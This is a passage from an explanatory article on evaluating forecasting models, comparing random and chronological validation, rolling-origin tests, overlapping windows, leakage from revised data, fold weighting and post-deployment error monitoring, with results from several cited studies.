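| Gain, proposed split, all eight tables | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
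| Gain, proposed split, without the two tables | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Change in standard deviation, random validation | +456% | +105% | +616% |
| Change in standard deviation, proposed split | −15% | −31% | +9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from those two tables, whose row counts Cai and Ye also identify as the most uneven over time. Random validation improved the three boosted models' temperature forecasts by between 0.9% and 1.7%, but on loan defaults it lowered XGBoost's AUC by 2.0% and LightGBM's by 2.9%.

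The instability comes partly from how Cai and Ye measured it. The standard deviation for random validation covers three different draws with 15 random starts each, while the other splits have only one version. But variation between draws also matters to a forecaster, who has to use whichever draw comes up. On loan defaults, the standard deviation of XGBoost's AUC rose from 0.0005 to 0.0091. With the proposed split, CatBoost had the best average rank of all the models.

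In a later paper, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), the same two researchers note that no standard training procedure exists for such data. Their comparison also leaves the validation rows out of the final model, so a chronological split excludes the newest data from training. The retailer's step 6 refits the model with those rows included, which should recover much of the benefit of newer data without choosing validation rows at random.

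These experiments concern how to build a model and do not support using a random test set to estimate its future error. Cai and Ye scored every model on rows later than all the data used to train and tune it. They used random validation rows only to choose settings, and the scores on those rows could still be far too optimistic. A retailer who tunes on random rows from 2023 and 2024 still needs to test on forecast origins in 2025 to estimate how large the model's errors will be.

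## What repeated rolling evaluation can and cannot show

Thirteen origins in 2025 give the retailer 13 sets of errors as well as an average. Suppose the MAE is 9 loaves in twelve of the 28-day windows and 22 in the last one, which ends on New Year's Eve. The average is 10, but the separate results show that the model works for most of the year and is much less accurate in December, so the retailer can plan the Christmas stock by hand. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) argues that several origins expose a model to seasonal patterns, trends and anomalies that a single window may miss.

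Using many origins also gives a more stable estimate of the error at each horizon. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compared 30-day forecasts of daily electricity use in 38 houses, made from 48 weekly origins. The table shows each model's error divided by that of a same-weekday seasonal forecast. Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained on other time series, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer is one trained on the houses' own data.

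| Model | Next day | Days 1 to 7 | Days 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| XGBoost | 0.768 | 0.796 | 0.809 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.880 |

LightGBM's next-day error is 6% higher than Chronos-2's, but their errors are equal over 30 days. With only one origin, the next-day comparison would depend on a single day.

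A single-split test fits each model once, so it can't show how refitting affects the forecasts. With many origins, a forecaster can repeat the test under different refitting schedules, as Zanotti did, or keep the same schedule and shift the days on which refitting happens.

### One station, two verdicts

A single split and a rolling-origin evaluation can lead to opposite conclusions about boosted trees. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) studied daily PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at a station in Elche, Spain. They forecast one to seven days ahead and used the RMSE to measure skill relative to persistence.

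On a single chronological split, XGBoost beat persistence at all seven horizons, with skill between 0.231 and 0.299. Under rolling origins with monthly refits, its skill was −0.192 at one day, close to zero from two to four days, and between 0.067 and 0.137 from five to seven days. The third model, SARIMA, is a classical method that forecasts from recent values, recent errors and a weekly cycle. Its skill under rolling origins was positive at every horizon, from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six days, and always higher than XGBoost's.

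However, the two tests covered different years. The single split used 2017 to 2022 for training and 2023 for testing, while the rolling origins covered 2020 to 2023 in 47 monthly folds. The first rolling models were trained only on 2017 to 2019, and in 2017 the station had valid readings for 51% of days. XGBoost's lower skill could therefore come from harder years, thinner training data or the monthly refits. Comparing only the 2023 folds with the single split would have removed the difference in years. García Crespi and colleagues report single-split results for XGBoost but not for SARIMA, so their results show a reversal between XGBoost and persistence but cannot show one between XGBoost and SARIMA.

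The averaging method may also have lowered XGBoost's score. The reported skill appears to be a mean over monthly folds, although the paper's pseudocode pools the squared errors first. Skill can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few months in which persistence does very well can lower the mean a lot. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 6 in each of two months, while persistence has an RMSE of 3 in one and 12 in the other. The monthly skills are −1 and 0.5, which average −0.25, but pooling the squared errors gives a skill of +0.31.

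Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because XGBoost's one-day-ahead forecasts failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. García Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one station and ran no significance tests.

### The same dates at 790 stations

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, repeated the comparison at 425 European and 365 US stations to find out how common such reversals are. They used the same three kinds of model and scored the same dates under both methods, the seven days after the start of each month over the last two years of each series.

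Monahan and da Silva trained the models once for the single split, on the first 75% of the data before those two years, and refitted them every month for the rolling origins. They counted a change of winner when the two methods gave different best models at four or more of the seven horizons. They also moved the training cut-off of the single split and the refitting dates of the rolling test, to see how often the winner changes when the method stays the same.

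| Share of stations where the winner changed | Europe, 3 models | US, 3 models | Europe, 9 models | US, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split against rolling origins | 35.3% | 31.5% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Rolling origins, refits moved by 15 days | 4.9% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 27.4% |
| Single split, training cut-off moved | 0.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 16.2% |

Switching methods changed the winner far more often than moving dates within one method did. When Monahan and da Silva applied the fixed procedure to European stations they had not used before, the rate was lower but still substantial. It was 20.3% at 271 more stations away from traffic and industry, and 23.1% at 520 stations near them.

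Their other measure compares the full ranking of the three models, which contains three pairs. The score at each horizon is two-thirds of the number of pairs whose order differs. The European average of 0.801 therefore means that 1.2 pairs changed order per horizon on average, compared with an expected 1.5 for two random rankings. Moving the refits by 15 days gave 0.230, or about one changed pair for every three horizons.

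The cause of the large difference between the methods is unclear. In the single split, the training data ended a median of 637 days before the test period in Europe, but closing this gap only reduced the score from 0.801 to 0.773. The main remaining difference is that only one method refits every month. That seems to conflict with Zanotti's finding that refitting hardly affects accuracy, but when models are nearly equal, a tiny change in accuracy is enough to change the winner. A Diebold–Mariano test found a significant difference between models at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and rankings were less stable at the others. Under rolling origins, a procedure that keeps every model statistically indistinguishable from the best kept all three in 65% of cases.

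A change of winner can therefore make very little difference to a forecaster's error, and the count doesn't show how much. Each horizon is also tested from only about 24 origins. At Elche, PM10 averages 20 micrograms per cubic metre but has reached 218. If 23 forecasts miss by 8 and one misses by 150 on a day of Saharan dust, the RMSE is 32 instead of 8, and that one day can decide which model wins.

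Monahan and da Silva also reran the Elche station on another version of its data. The winner did not change at any horizon, and XGBoost's one-day skill under rolling origins was +0.128 instead of −0.192. With a stricter filter for incomplete data, the skill fell to −0.148, but SARIMA did not regain its lead. When they tried 30 refitting calendars, the choice of calendar accounted for 88.5% of the variation in one-day skill among the variants they tested. None of the one-day differences between the three models was significant.

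Identical test dates were essential. In an earlier version of the 15-day check, the scored dates also moved, and the ranking score was 0.721, almost as high as for switching methods. With the dates held fixed, it was 0.230. In a nine-model comparison where only 0.5% of the scored forecasts matched, the winner changed at 85.9% of stations, compared with 22.8% when the dates were identical. The household electricity study avoided this problem with a check, before scoring, that all models had forecast the same combinations of house, origin and horizon.

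Both pollution studies compare one chronological method with another, so they provide no evidence about random holdout. Neither study tested the winning models on later data, so they can't show which method picks the better model. XGBoost won under both methods at 55.5% of the European stations.

### Overlapping windows

Errors from overlapping windows are not independent. In the household study, each house had 48 windows of 30 days, but they covered only 359 days. Each day appeared in four windows on average, and only about 12 windows could fit into that period without overlapping.

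The overlap can be much greater. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, tested whether search data improved LightGBM forecasts in 400-day windows that moved forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 399 days. One pair of series had 982 windows from 1,381 days, a period that fits only three non-overlapping windows. Velichko and Mahmoud therefore treat the share of windows with a positive result as a sign of how long an effect persisted, not as a count of successful trials.

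Overlap between windows also makes results look persistent when they are not. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) shows this with independent random values. Two successive 36-period averages share 35 values, so their correlation is 35/36, or 0.97, although the values themselves are unpredictable. Similarly, a model that does well in one 28-day window will usually do well in the window that starts a day later, because the two share 27 days.

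Ignoring the overlap between windows leads to false discoveries. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) measured this for models that classify stretches of a time series. A test that treated every window as independent falsely detected a difference in 5.4% of cases without overlap and 16.9% with 75% overlap. Correcting for correlation between windows reduced the second rate to 7.2%.

But that correction barely helped in testing whether a result would hold for new people. The false-positive rate was 72.4% with independent windows, 66.2% with the correction and 5.5% when each person counted as one observation. Similarly, the retailer should count each shop once when asking about new shops. When asking about future months, it should count each separate period once, however many shops the period covers.

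*Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a forecasting system for pharmaceutical sales, suggests estimating uncertainty by resampling whole origins, so that the effects of shared shocks stay together. In the pollution study, Monahan and da Silva similarly resampled whole countries or US states, because neighbouring stations behave alike.

### A single history

Adding more origins can't test a model on a kind of event that the record doesn't contain. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that forecasts of French electricity demand were usually off by about 1%, but by around 5% in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown. They trained their models on data from 2012 to August 2019, so even testing from an origin on every day of that period would not have covered a national lockdown.

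Obst and colleagues used additive models, which sum separate smooth effects for temperature, time of year and other inputs. They adjusted the size of each effect as new data arrived, and used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, to anticipate the change in France. The adaptive models came close to pre-pandemic accuracy. Adapting this way shortens the period of large errors but can't estimate those errors beforehand. Boosted trees would also need a way to adapt, such as refitting with more weight on recent rows.

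Investors face the same problem when they test a strategy on past prices. *A Geometric Approach To Asset Allocation With Investor Views* (2024) points out that such a test covers only one realisation of the market, and mentions simulated price histories as an alternative. A retailer could test its forecasts on simulated sales that include a sudden drop or a lost supplier. However, the simulation would include only the kinds of change that someone thought of, and the results would depend on the chosen size of each change.

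The test period can also be unusual without a dramatic event. In the household study, the seasonal forecast's error over the first week was 14% lower in the test year than over the four years before it, because electricity use was less volatile. Every model therefore looked more accurate than it would in a typical year. Dividing by the seasonal forecast's error on the same days makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't show how large an error a household should expect in kilowatt-hours. LightGBM's MAE over the first week was 5.7 kWh a day. In a year as volatile as the earlier ones, it would be about 6.7 kWh if LightGBM kept the same advantage over the seasonal forecast.

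### How much the early origins should count

With an expanding window, the models tested at early origins are weaker because they have less training data. Starting later reduces this problem but leaves fewer origins to evaluate. Another option is to keep all the origins and give the recent ones more weight.

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, analysed this for choosing between models under a sliding window. The bound on how much worse the chosen model can be than the best one has a part for drift, which shrinks as weight moves to recent folds, and a part for noise, which is proportional to

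$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2},$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The noise is smallest with equal weights. If the errors of different windows are independent and equally noisy, $1/\sum_k w_k^2$ is the number of equally weighted origins that would give the same precision. For the retailer's 13 origins, the options compare as follows.

| Weights | Share of the latest origin | Equivalent number of origins |
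|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 13 |
| Growing in equal steps | 14% | 10.1 |
| Halving every three origins back | 22% | 7.9 |
| Latest origin only | 100% | 1 |

Whether it helps to weight recent folds more heavily depends on whether changes last. In US earnings data from 1975 to 2025, Baranovski compared simple regressions that each used one characteristic of a worker. Sex was the best single predictor of pay until 1982, and education was best from 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, choosing by the latest fold alone led to a switch to education almost at once, while weighting all folds equally delayed the switch until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest fold was so noisy that choosing by it alone did three to four times worse than using weights that halve at regular intervals.

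Flight delays gave the opposite result. Departure hour was the best single predictor in 137 of 186 months, and other predictors led only briefly. With at least 250 flights a month, equal weights were best and using only the latest fold was worst, because that meant following changes that did not last. Weights that halve at a fixed rate were never the worst of the three in either data set. Baranovski's regressions are much simpler than boosted trees, so the experiments show the trade-off but not which weights a retailer should use.

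*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) favors weights that grow as a power of time. It argues that exponential weights count only a fixed number of recent points, however long the record gets, so the comparison stays noisy. In its experiments, switching from equal weights to weights proportional to time gave most of the improvement in model selection, and steeper growth added little.

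Giving recent origins more weight has another drawback for the retailer. The last origin covers December, one-thirteenth of the test year, but it would count for 22% of the average if the weights halved every three origins going back in time. The average would then mostly reflect errors in late autumn and at Christmas. Equal weights over a full year are safer for estimating the annual error, but the retailer can weight recent origins more heavily to choose between models when there is evidence of a lasting change.

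### Values nobody had at the time

A test that uses only data dated before each origin can still include figures that nobody had at the time, because organisations revise their data. *Forecasting* calls such a test pseudo real time and warns that it may exaggerate accuracy. Suppose some of the retailer's shops report late, so sales for the latest day are 10% too low until the next week. The historical file has the corrected figures. The trees therefore use complete lag values in every test, but values that are 10% too low in real forecasts.

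Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, show how large the effect can be. A Google system that writes forecasting software had apparently predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season 11% better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams. But the Google forecasts came from a later test on revised data, while the ensemble's forecasters used the figures available each week. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the newest available figure later changed.

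| Later revision of the newest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's error relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two were equally accurate where the data hardly changed. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains almost all of the gain.

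The best remedy is to keep dated copies of the data, often called vintages, and to load at each origin the copy that existed on that day. Velichko and Mahmoud used a single fixed archive from August 2024, which lets others repeat their calculations, but a forecast for 2021 would still use the figures as they stood in 2024. A retailer without old copies can start saving one every day for later evaluations.

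Another remedy is to make forecasts before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that enforces this for energy series. But *fev-bench* (2025) notes that developers must then wait months for the results. In the 2025/26 season, Google's revised system competed in real time and ranked first for all three diseases in the contest. Bracher and Funk do not think this contradicts their finding, because the method had changed and relative performance varies from season to season.

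### The period after the last origin

Good results in 13 windows don't guarantee a good result in the next one. Even if nothing changes, the next window has a 1 in 14 chance of being worse than all 13 tested ones, since any of the 14 is equally likely to be the worst. If the 13 windows have a mean MAE of 10 loaves and a standard deviation of 2.5, an MAE of 15 in the next window would not be surprising.

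The retailer therefore has to keep measuring errors once the model is in use and compare them with the errors from the rolling evaluation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams* (2024) recommends watching for worse forecasts instead of changes in the input data. A change in the inputs, such as a new product range, may not make the forecasts worse, and one series of losses is simpler to follow than many series of inputs. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) explains that standard methods for spotting abnormal data can't be applied directly to forecast losses, because the losses depend on one another and often shift.

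An alarm that sounds whenever a 28-day window is worse than every window in the test would go off by chance about once a year. It would also be slow, because the last error of a window arrives 28 days after the forecast. Checking every day would be faster, but the windows would overlap again. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Premise Is the Problem* that overlapping forecast periods and correlated errors can set off alarms when no harmful change has occurred.

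Han and colleagues also found that repeatedly updating a model can hide a lasting change from a monitor that tracks its errors, while the original, unchanged model gives a clearer signal. The retailer can keep running the January model, without refitting it, alongside the one it refits every four weeks. If the January model's errors grow while the refitted model's stay level, demand has probably changed and the refits are keeping up.
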